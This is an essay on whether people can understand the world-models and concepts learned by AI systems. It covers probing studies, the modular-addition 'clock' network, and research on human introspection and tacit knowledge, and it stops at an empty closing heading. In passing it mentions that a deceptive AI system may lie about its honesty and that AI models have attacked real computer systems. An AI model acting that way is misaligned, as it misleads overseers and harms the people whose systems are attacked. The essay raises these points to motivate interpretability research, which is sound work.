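# Whether the World-Models of AI Systems Can Be Made Understandable to People

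## World-models, concepts and degrees of understanding

An AI system's world-model is the part of its learned knowledge that represents how things are and how they change. The system uses it to predict and plan. In modern systems, the world-model and the concepts that make it up form during training rather than being written by hand. The question is whether people could understand those concepts, and what would count as understanding them.

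Ordinary software doesn't raise this question, because a programmer specified each thing it does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares training an AI system to growing a plant. Developers choose the conditions, as a gardener chooses the water, the light and the trellis, but they cannot explain the details of the resulting structure.

People want to understand that structure partly to check what AI systems believe and intend. Asking a system whether it is honest will not settle much, since a deceptive system may lie about that too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic now investigates cases in which AI models attacked real computer systems, and that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. People also hope to learn what the systems know. Sharkey,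 Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of protein folding: if an AI system outperforms every human-designed tool at this task, it presumably represents something about proteins that biologists have not yet discovered.

### Networks, activations and concepts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a word or a picture, first becomes a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for an input is called an activation. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones.

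Most positions in the list (called "neurons") don't stand for just one thing. Amodei recalls that his colleagues found a few neurons with a clear meaning in language models, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

According to the survey *World Models* (2026), a world-model should learn states that make future outcomes predictable, not just reproduce observations. For example, a network has a world-model of a ball game if it tracks where the ball is and can predict where it will be next. Storing screenshots of the game is not enough. Some AI systems contain a separate network that engineers trained as a simulator. But in a language model, which learns to predict the next piece of a text, any knowledge of the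 world is spread through the same weights as everything else.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept in this sense, but the word "bank" is not, because it can mean a lender or the side of a river. The definition allows for concepts that have no human word.

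### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a network represents, say, the position of a ball, researchers usually start by training a probe, a simple classifier or formula that predicts the position from the network's activations. They run the network on thousands of inputs, record the activations and the true position each time, and fit the probe on some of these examples. If the probe succeeds on inputs left out of the fitting, the activations contain information about the position.

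A successful probe shows only that information is present in an activation, which is a weak condition. Activations are computed from the input, so a good enough probe may recover facts that were already visible there. A network can also carry information that it never uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) summarises earlier work in which probes scored well on properties that the model did not need for its task. Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they change an activation and observe the output. If they shift the part that supposedly encodes a ball's position, and the network then predicts a ball in the corresponding new place, the network was using that information.

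*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applies both tools to two game simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS compresses each video frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An agent can then practise inside the predicted game. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* reports that after two hours of real play, IRIS's average score across 26 Atari games was slightly above the human average, though it beat humans on only 10 of them. DIAMOND produces frames by starting from noise and removing it in steps.

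Zhang took 10,000 frames each from the games Breakout and Pong, read the true state of play from the game's memory, and fitted probes at every layer. The Breakout scores below are from the simplest (linear) probes at the best layer. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative scores are worse than that.

| What the probe had to predict | From raw pixels | From IRIS | From DIAMOND |
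|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Game score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect figures for the paddle and the score are the least informative, because a probe can get them from the raw pixels too. The main finding is about the ball. The probe could not read the ball's position from the pixels alone, but it could from both simulators' internal representations, fairly well horizontally and rather poorly vertically. Both did much better (0.95 or more) in Pong, which has no bricks to clutter the picture.

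At one of DIAMOND's later layers in Breakout, a linear probe scored −0.27 on the ball's horizontal position, while a small neural network probe scored 0.91 on the same activations. Whether the activations were "readable" therefore depended on the probe.

Zhang's interventions are less convincing. Shifting an IRIS activation along the direction found by the probe changed the model's predictions, and larger shifts changed them more (a correlation of 0.97). Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. But Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, and a large enough shift in almost any direction will change a network's predictions. It would be convincing if shifting the ball's represented position to the left also moved the predicted ball left. The probes were also applied to single frames, so the study is more informative about how IRIS and DIAMOND represent the state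 of a game than about how they represent change.

Internal evidence can also conflict with behaviour. Researchers have found what looks like a sound picture of the board inside networks that learned Othello from lists of moves, yet behavioural tests of such networks cast doubt on how sound it is. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that nobody should conclude from behavioural tests alone that a network lacks a robust world-model, unless they can show that the tests drew out everything the network can do. That seems fair, but a successful probe of a network's internals does not establish robustness either.

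### Four degrees of understanding

People mean different things by "we understand this part of the network", which causes a good deal of disagreement about interpretability. Four degrees of understanding are worth distinguishing.

The least demanding degree of understanding is locating a concept, which means knowing which direction or component in the model represents it. Zhang, for example, located the concept of the ball. The researcher has to choose the concept before searching for it, so this method finds only concepts that people already have.

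Naming starts from the activations, where someone notices a recurring pattern and finds a description that fits it. A correct name may be of little use by itself. For example, a person can know that the curved lines on a weather map are isobars without knowing which way the wind will blow.

Unlike the map-reader, the forecaster can think and predict with a concept. Someone who understands a network's concept to this degree can use it in their own reasoning to predict what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding at roughly this level. In their definition, someone understands how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it.

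The most demanding degree of understanding is a full breakdown, in which people divide the concept and the machinery around it into simpler parts until nothing is left unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) argues that this matters for safety because the network could behave oddly in any unexplained part without anyone noticing, and nobody can give a worst-case guarantee about that part.

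The degrees of understanding do not strictly build on one another. An engineer can locate a direction and use it to steer a model while having little idea how it works. Barez and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as an explanation.

A claim that a network is interpretable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom and to what degree. Barez and colleagues call the field's methods largely "human-centric", meaning that they aim for an understanding people can reason about. But people differ in expertise and time. A specialist may have a month to study a network, while a judge may have an afternoon. The reader may also be another AI system, or the owner of the mind being read. Some hold that people can read their own world-models in a way that no outsider can.

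### A worked example: addition on a circle

In the best-known case of researchers working out the method a network had learned, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, January 2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. They showed the network 30% of all possible pairs, which at first it only memorised. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, so it must have acquired a general method.

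Clock arithmetic is the everyday version. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The method is easiest to follow with a small prime such as 7. Place the numbers 0 to 6 around a circle, each 360/7 = 51.4 degrees on from the last. To add 5 and 4, turn each into its angle:

- 5 becomes 257.1 degrees.
- 4 becomes 205.7 degrees.
- Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn and 102.9 degrees over.

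The number at 102.9 degrees is 2, and 5 + 4 = 9 is indeed 2 modulo 7.

The network never handles an angle directly. It stores the point on the circle by its two coordinates, the cosine and the sine, and combines them according to identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the angle of the sum. A gap of zero gives the highest score, 1. In the small example, the answer 2 scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, which is a small margin. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998.

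The remedy is to use several circles at once. On a second circle, let each number sit three steps on from the last instead of one. The sum still lands on 2, but different wrong answers now lie close to it, and adding the scores pulls the right one clear:

| Possible answer | Score, steps of one | Score, steps of three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
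| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |

The network of Nanda and colleagues used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

People understand this network well enough to have located the concept in it. Nanda and colleagues took the table of numbers the network uses to encode its inputs and applied a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into regular waves. Nearly everything fell on six frequencies, five of which the later parts of the network use. Interventions supported this finding, since removing any one of the five from the output made the error much larger, and removing everything except the five cut it by 70%.

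The researchers could name what they found because they already knew that a wave of a certain frequency is a position on a circle, and that combining two waves by those identities is a rotation. Someone who didn't know trigonometry would have seen the same weights as a table of decimals. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues that people could decode the network only because they recognised Fourier structure, and thinks admirers of the result usually miss this. Park is arguing for the funding of mathematics and has a reason to put the point strongly, but the history supports the claim. Sharkey and colleagues likewise note that researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect, and that a person might simply have added and carried. Discovering the strategy took more mathematics than understanding the explanation, which anyone who can read a clock can follow.

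The concept also let people predict a network's behaviour, most clearly in a network that used a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slight change of design leads to this other method. The "clock" network adds the angles, while the "pizza" network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and checks which slice it falls in. Understanding this method lets a person predict a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, as do 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The method therefore cannot distinguish the pairs, although their sums differ. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the two numbers, as predicted. The clock network did not show this pattern.

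A full explanation took longer. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. They had described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle part, a block of 512 neurons, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Yip and colleagues, who included one of the original team, explained that block for the pizza version nearly two years later. Together, the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle. In 2026 He, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, presented what they call a full mechanistic interpretation of a still simpler, two-layer network. Each neuron follows a single frequency and contributes a noisy signal, and the neurons are spread so evenly around the circle that the noise cancels. They also explain which frequency comes to dominate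 in each neuron, and why.

Several groups worked over three years to understand a network that adds two numbers below 113. Their work shows that researchers can identify a mechanism and still be far from understanding it fully, even when the mathematics is old and familiar to them. A larger network would not necessarily take proportionately longer, because later groups built on the first result and methods improved.

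### Larger models since

The circle has since appeared in models that nobody designed to contain it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures of numbers and arrived at the same trigonometric identities. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a variant of the clock in three general-purpose language models with six to eight billion weights each. These models encode a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of 10 tracks the last digit, and the circle of 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even.

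Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix formula by giving a model a sum with the wrong first number, replacing the activation for that number with the one the formula predicts for the right number, and measuring how far the model moved back towards the right answer. Inserting the true activation moved it by 8.34 on their scale, and the helix by 7.21, so the formula captured most of what the model uses for addition. The helix did worse on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, where a generic statistical summary of the activations worked better. This suggests that these models represent something more about numbers that no one has yet described. Other researchers dispute that there is a single algorithm, and attribute the models' arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons.

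Outside arithmetic, most of the progress has been in locating and naming concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features, directions with a recognisable meaning, in a mid-sized commercial model, and had another AI system write descriptions of them. Strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. His colleagues also traced short chains of reasoning. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. This goes some way towards letting people use a model's concepts to make predictions. But Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million is about 3% or less.

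Few researchers now treat a full breakdown of such a model as the next goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would help directly with safety. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, whose interpretability team had long aimed to decompose models completely and now favours work that should produce useful results within six to eighteen months. One of his reasons is that models have got better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to read and more need to examine the models' internal workings.

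## How far people can interpret their own concepts

If we can't yet break a large network down completely, it matters whether a less complete understanding would be enough. For comparison, people know a great deal about the world and seem able to inspect much of what they know, although nobody can break a human brain down neuron by neuron.

Thane Ruthenis (2025), an independent AI alignment researcher, builds an argument on this comparison in *Research Agenda*. Ruthenis hopes to construct a world-model that people can read even though it contains more knowledge than they have. Ruthenis answers the objection that any advanced world-model is bound to be a mess by arguing that every person already has a readable one in their head.

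### The argument from human minds

The argument begins with people's ability to retrieve their concepts, understand what they mean and combine them in new ways. Someone who knows about cats and allergies can see why a sneezing friend won't look after the cat, even if the situation has never come up before. Ruthenis calls a world-model "autosymbolic" if the mind containing it can read it as a structure of symbols in this way.

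People can keep only a handful of things in working memory at once, yet they reason about economies and living bodies. Ruthenis attributes this to chunking, which means treating a group of parts as a single unit. Most people can't hold the digits 191419391945 in mind, but they can easily hold them as the years 1914, 1939 and 1945. With a complicated subject, people chunk in layers. A biologist learns about cells, then tissues as arrangements of cells, then organs as arrangements of tissues, and never has to think about every cell in the body.

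The layers also help in the other direction. Suppose someone wants to predict how a political crisis will affect an acquaintance at a large company. They can first work out how the crisis will affect the economy, then what that means for the company, and then what it means for the acquaintance's job. They can ignore every other company.

Ruthenis concludes that people can understand the world in steps, each easy to grasp for someone who has grasped the ones before it. Human world-models are powerful and can be broken down into such steps, so a powerful and readable world-model must be possible. Ruthenis also infers that the world has a layered structure, since otherwise people could not understand it this way.

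A commenter replied that the premise is false in the vast majority of domains, and gave examples:

- People ride bicycles, pick things up and touch-type without being able to read off how they do it. If they could, they should find it much easier to do the same tasks with the other hand.
- People see perfectly well, but learning to paint takes years. Someone who could inspect their own visual knowledge would have little left to learn.
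- Almost everyone can produce grammatical sentences and spot errors, but a teacher usually has to tell them what the rules are.

The commenter allowed that some people may roughly understand their own abstract thinking. But the commenter thought the right comparison was with competent, experienced people in each domain, because Ruthenis wants a system that outperforms them.

The example of the other hand is the weakest of these. A piano teacher may know exactly what a pupil's left hand should do, but the pupil still needs to practice. Typing is also arguably a skill rather than part of a world-model. Vision and grammar are harder to set aside, because seeing tells people how things are, and a speaker's sense of grammar predicts which sentences other people will produce and accept.

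Ruthenis replied that the commenter was missing the larger point. A person can call cats, trees and grammar to mind, understand them and use them to solve problems, so every human concept is readable in this sense. Ruthenis granted that people have to reverse-engineer their own instincts and cannot define most concepts in basic mathematical operations, but argued that an adult's conscious knowledge, including all of science and technology, is a vast structure that people have already interpreted. Ruthenis added that people would learn an enormous amount if they understood a superhuman world-model equally well. The commenter accepted that last point but objected to the appeal to science, which many people built together.

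Ruthenis had already conceded, in a footnote to the original post, that some parts of human world-models may be open only to intuition. Ruthenis would still count an artificial world-model as "symbolic enough" if people understood it as well as their own and could be confident that they understood it correctly. But Ruthenis expects to end up with a world-model that people can understand completely.

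### Using a concept and explaining it

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two abilities as one. A person may be able to use a concept, and report that they are using it, without being able to explain how they decide which cases it covers. Ruthenis's examples are about use, and the commenter's are mostly about explanation.

People can use the concept "cat" to report that they saw one, guess that it will chase a mouse, or imagine it wearing a hat. They are much worse at saying how they recognise one. The obvious features, such as fur, whiskers, pointed ears and a tail, also describe a fox, and a sphynx cat has no fur. Programmers never managed to write a list of features that let a computer reliably recognise cats in photographs. Neural networks eventually learned to do it from labelled examples instead.

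With a grammatical rule, people may not even have a concept to report. English speakers shorten "want to" in "Who do you wanna invite?", but most would not ask "Who do you wanna win?" about the contestants in a race. Linguists' usual explanation is that "who" in the second question belongs between "want" and "to", as in "you want *who* to win", and that the gap it leaves blocks the shortening. Any speaker can retrieve the concept "grammar", as Ruthenis says, but very few can retrieve this rule, although they have followed it since childhood.

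Experts often can't explain how they apply their concepts either. Hatcheries employ people to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, when the two look almost identical. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that these experts say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, although they can sort the chicks correctly. Horsey compares them with chess players who simply "see" a good move, and asks whether there is anything unusual about such experts. The cat example suggests there isn't, since most people tell cats from foxes in much the same way.

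Chunking makes it likely that people can use some concepts they can't explain. A chunk saves effort because a person can use it without thinking about its parts, but that person may not be able to identify the parts if asked. Ruthenis's argument therefore explains how people reason about large subjects with a small memory, but leaves open whether they know what their chunks contain.

### Reports of one's own reasons

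People offer explanations, often fluent ones, of how they reached a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people form these explanations by working out what would plausibly lead a person to that judgement, not by observing their own thinking. The explanation is correct if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

One of their examples was an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and Maier asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Most people were stuck until Maier, wandering around the room, casually set a cord swinging. They then typically found it within 45 seconds.

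When Maier asked people how the idea had come to them, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and only after persistent questioning. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had played no part.

In one of their own experiments, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them questions such as to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When asked directly about the pairs, about a third of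 the students agreed that these had probably had an effect. Even this was poor evidence of self-knowledge, because for some answers far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

In a shop, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

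These results are less general than they can seem. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them. But they predicted the real influences no better than the participants did, so their attempt to bias the selection largely failed. Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly could not report, and that some of the related studies used the wrong statistical tests.

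*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a philosophical objection to the usual reading of the stocking experiment. It argues that the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process rather than a part of it, so failing to notice its effect does not show that people cannot observe themselves deciding. This seems right as far as it goes, but a shopper may compare the stockings, find that the last pair feels nicest, and report this accurately without knowing why it felt nicest. An investigator who wants to know why a person or an AI system acted as it did will usually want to know that underlying cause.

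The best evidence for self-knowledge is more recent. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then said how heavily they had weighed each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the actual choices.

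The match was close. The correlation, which would be 1 if the patterns agreed perfectly, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Between 35% and 47% of participants also correctly identified which shortcuts they had used to reach a decision, compared with 17% expected by chance. When the researchers asked 147 experts in decision-making to predict the correlation for homes, the average answer was only 0.44.

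Morris and colleagues tested whether participants had simply drawn conclusions from watching their own choices, as an outsider could. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. These observers did clearly worse than the participants, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. People evidently knew something about their own choices that observers could not infer from seeing them.

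The experiment's design made accurate introspection easier, though. Participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose. More importantly, the options were presented as lists of attributes already put into words. A participant could report that the kitchen mattered a lot without having to look at a kitchen and say what made it good. Morris and colleagues and Nisbett and Wilson may therefore both be right. People can often report how they weigh considerations presented to them in words, but they often miss influences that nobody has pointed out.

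### Rules that people follow but cannot state

Natural grammar is hard to study because speakers have had decades of practice and some schooling. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber avoided this problem by inventing a grammar that nobody could have seen before. An artificial grammar is a set of rules about which letters may follow which. A small one might require every string to start with V, continue with any number of Ts and end with M, which would allow VTM and VTTTM but not VMT. The grammars in experiments have several branches and loops, so the rules are hard to spot. One of them produces strings such as "vttvtrm" and "xmmxrvm".

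*Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* describes the standard procedure. People memorise a set of strings that look meaningless. They are told afterwards that the strings followed rules, and they then try to pick out which new strings follow the same rules. They typically do better than chance, although they can say almost nothing about the rules. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which ten people were right 65% of the time when they said they were literally guessing, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect was modest, the group was small and scores varied widely, but many other experiments have also found above-chance sorting.

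Researchers have not settled what people learn in artificial grammar experiments. The meta-analysis *Does complexity matter?* lists three rival accounts: people pick up how likely each letter is to follow another, remember whole examples, or acquire the abstract rules. Trotter, Monaghan and colleagues (2019) treat the question as still open in *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments*.

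The answer affects what the experiments show about hidden knowledge. Someone who has noticed only that VT is common and that strings never begin with R can beat chance, and might be able to report both facts. But if the experimenter asks for the rules of the grammar, that person can only answer "I don't know". The person has no hidden grammar to report, and the experimenter has asked the wrong question. A researcher could make the same mistake by searching a network for a neat rule when the network relies on many rough regularities.

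*Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* cites experiments in which people were more likely to learn a grammar without awareness when it was complex than when it was simple, though some psychologists doubt that unconscious learning of this kind exists at all. The result would make sense if people can consciously learn only what comes in pieces small enough to fit into working memory, and learn the rest in some other way.

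### How well people understand everyday devices

Both sides in the exchange assume that people at least know what they consciously understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people overestimate even their conscious understanding, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required real understanding, and read an expert's account.

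Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. The drop was about half a standard deviation in two of the studies. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The question "How does this work?" can refer to either kind of knowledge. This is again the difference between using something and being able to explain it.

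Later studies have also found the drop in ratings, but its meaning is less certain. In the first experiment in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated how well they understood six devices, tried to explain one of them, and rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the other five devices as well as the one they had tried to explain. Since second ratings are often lower than first ones, two further experiments included people who copied out a text instead of explaining anything. The effect remained and extended to unrelated subjects. For example, people who had tried to explain a zipper felt they knew less about how snow forms.

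People learn nothing new about snow by failing to explain a zipper, so at least part of the drop is probably a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of particular gaps. In a well-known extension of the work, Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who had to explain how a policy works became more moderate about it. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three failed attempts to repeat this result, each with between 306 and 405 participants.

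Testing people's knowledge is better than relying on self-ratings, which are an indirect measure. At the University of Liverpool, 81 students, prospective students and parents tried to complete a sketch of a bicycle by drawing in the frame, pedals and chain. Of these, 44% made at least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. They most often got the chain wrong, typically by looping it around both wheels, which would prevent steering unless the chain could stretch. Poor drawing does not explain these mistakes, because 40% also went wrong when they only had to choose the correct picture. Among 68 keen cyclists, 9% made a mistake in the drawing.

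Almost all of the people who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride. The commenter used cycling as an example of a skill that nobody can put into words, but many of these people also lacked a correct picture of the bicycle itself, a simple machine whose parts are all visible. They could have gotten one by looking at a real bicycle for a minute. When people say they understand something in their own world-model, they may mean that they can use it, have seen it often, or could look it up.

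This also affects the standard in Ruthenis's footnote. Understanding an artificial world-model "as well as our own" is less demanding than it sounds, but the footnote also requires people to be confident that their understanding is accurate. People become confident easily, and this evidence suggests that their confidence is a poor guide to accuracy until someone has written the explanation down and used it to make predictions.

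### Making tacit knowledge explicit

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge". In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he observed that we can know more than we can tell. His standard example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how.

Polanyi noted that people can communicate much of what they know about a face if they have the right means. In his day, police had begun giving witnesses pictures of noses, mouths and other features to assemble into a good likeness. But he pointed out that a witness still has to match the remembered nose to a pictured one, and cannot say how they do that.

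He also gave a rule for keeping one's balance on a bicycle. For a given angle of lean, the rider should steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the curve should be a quarter as sharp. Cyclists do roughly this without knowing the rule, and knowing it will not keep a beginner upright, but an engineer can use it to predict what a cyclist will do. People who try to understand an AI system usually want to predict and check it, as the engineer does, rather than acquire its skills, so they may need less than a learner does.

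#### What the chick sexers could see

A study of chick sexers is the best demonstration that effort can help people interpret their own concepts. Irving Biederman, a vision psychologist, had looked at a published set of 18 photographs of male and female chicks' genitals on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference. He and Margaret Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important spot in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they could see that a tiny bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch.

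Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, put this on a sheet of instructions that took about a minute to read. The sheet explained how to find the bump and said that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks pointed or flat. They tested 36 students and academics on the 18 photographs, gave the sheet to about half of them, and then tested everyone again. They also tested five professionals. Rare and difficult types made up a larger share of the photographs than of real flocks, so the researchers calculated scores weighted by how common each type is in real flocks.

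| Group | Correct on the 18 photographs | Adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, before the instructions | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices, after the instructions | 84% | 89.8% |
| Novices without instructions, second attempt | 54.1% | not given |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the novices had learned to use much the same cue as the professionals, rather than a different one that also worked.

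The study does not show that a minute's reading can replace years of practice. The researchers worked out the rule from the same 18 photographs used in the test, so it may fit those better than it would fit new ones. The professionals had never seen such photographs and were used to live birds, which they can squeeze gently to make the bump clearer. On live birds they are right more than 98% of the time, at around a thousand chicks an hour. They reported needing about two and a half months to reach 95%, and several more years to learn the rare types in which the bump is misleading. Biederman and Shiffrar note that their novices had learned nothing about handling a chick.

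Even so, a substantial part of a skill that experts could barely describe fit on one page. None of the professionals could remember seeing such a diagram during training. Carlson identified where to look, and two outsiders who knew about shape perception supplied the description. Experts' failure to explain their skill is therefore weak evidence that no explanation exists.

#### Rules for expert systems

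In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems for many fields. These programs imitate a specialist by applying many if-then rules, most of which the programmers got by interviewing specialists. This sometimes worked well. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, used several hundred rules to identify infections and recommend antibiotics. In a blind comparison on meningitis cases, outside experts rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists.

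But interviewing was slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of the field, called acquiring knowledge its bottleneck. Specialists would state a general principle and then not follow it in a real case. Interviewers had to go through many cases with them to find out what would have changed their minds.

One alternative to asking specialists for their rules was to infer rules from their decisions. Michalski and Chilausky (1980) compared the two approaches on diseases of soybean plants. One set of rules came from interviews with a plant pathologist, and a program derived the other from several hundred plants with known diagnoses. On new plants, the interview rules ranked the correct disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules did so more than 97% of the time. A person could read both sets, so readable rules could capture the diagnosis very well even though the expert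 could not produce them on request.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to extract knowledge from a network, because a network can be queried far more times than an expert would have patience to answer. But the soybean rules depended on human observers to describe each plant, including the condition of its leaves and the appearance of its spots. The sheet for chick sexers likewise depended on readers who could already tell a round bump from a pointed one. In each case, people made the last step of a judgement explicit, but the perceptions it relied on stayed tacit, as with the witness who matches noses.

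#### Paying attention to one's own thinking

People might also get further by observing themselves more carefully. Morris (2025) argues in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* that some mental steps escape notice only because attention is elsewhere. The title refers to an experiment in which viewers busy with another task fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. When people are asked how common murder is, for instance, they may judge by how easily examples come to mind. With practice, they might catch themselves doing this, but they would probably still not observe how their memory finds the examples.

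Therapists and meditation teachers have long assumed that such training works. Morris admits that most of the evidence is indirect and expects at least some of the lower-level processes to remain inaccessible to introspection.

### From human minds to machines

Human minds show that a powerful world-model can have a readable part. People retrieve concepts such as "virus" and "inflation", combine them, teach them to others and use them to predict successfully. This refutes the claim that any advanced world-model must be too messy to read at all. It doesn't support Ruthenis's larger hope of a world-model that people can understand completely, since nobody has completely understood their own. The readable part of a human mind also depends constantly on an unreadable part that recognises cats and finds words.

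People may also be a misleadingly favourable example. If conscious thought can hold only a few items at once, the concepts people are conscious of will come in pieces of that size, whatever the rest of their knowledge is like. A network can combine thousands of numbers in a single step, so its concepts need not come in pieces that suit a human reader. (Language models may have a similar split between what they can put into words and what they process automatically.) Ruthenis argues that the small pieces come from the structure of the world, not from the limits of human memory. If so, a machine should find them too, but evidence from people alone cannot settle this, because all people have the same memory limits.

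The failures of introspection are not strong evidence against interpretability either. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments had only introspection to explain their own behavior, whereas researchers who study a network can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the same input as many times as they like. People worked out the method of the network that learned to add on a circle, even though the network could not report anything about it.

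People can use the concept "cat" without being able to explain it because the same brain that stores the concept also does the recognising. Someone who had never seen a cat, and was given only the word and its links to "mouse" and "allergy", could not tell whether there was one in the room. A person reading a machine's concept is in the same position unless the explanation ends in distinctions the reader can already draw, as "round" and "pointed" were for the novice chick sexers. Understanding a machine's world-model as well as one's own is therefore harder than Ruthenis suggests in the footnote, and how much harder depends on how many of those distinctions people and machines share.

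## Whether people and machines form the same concepts

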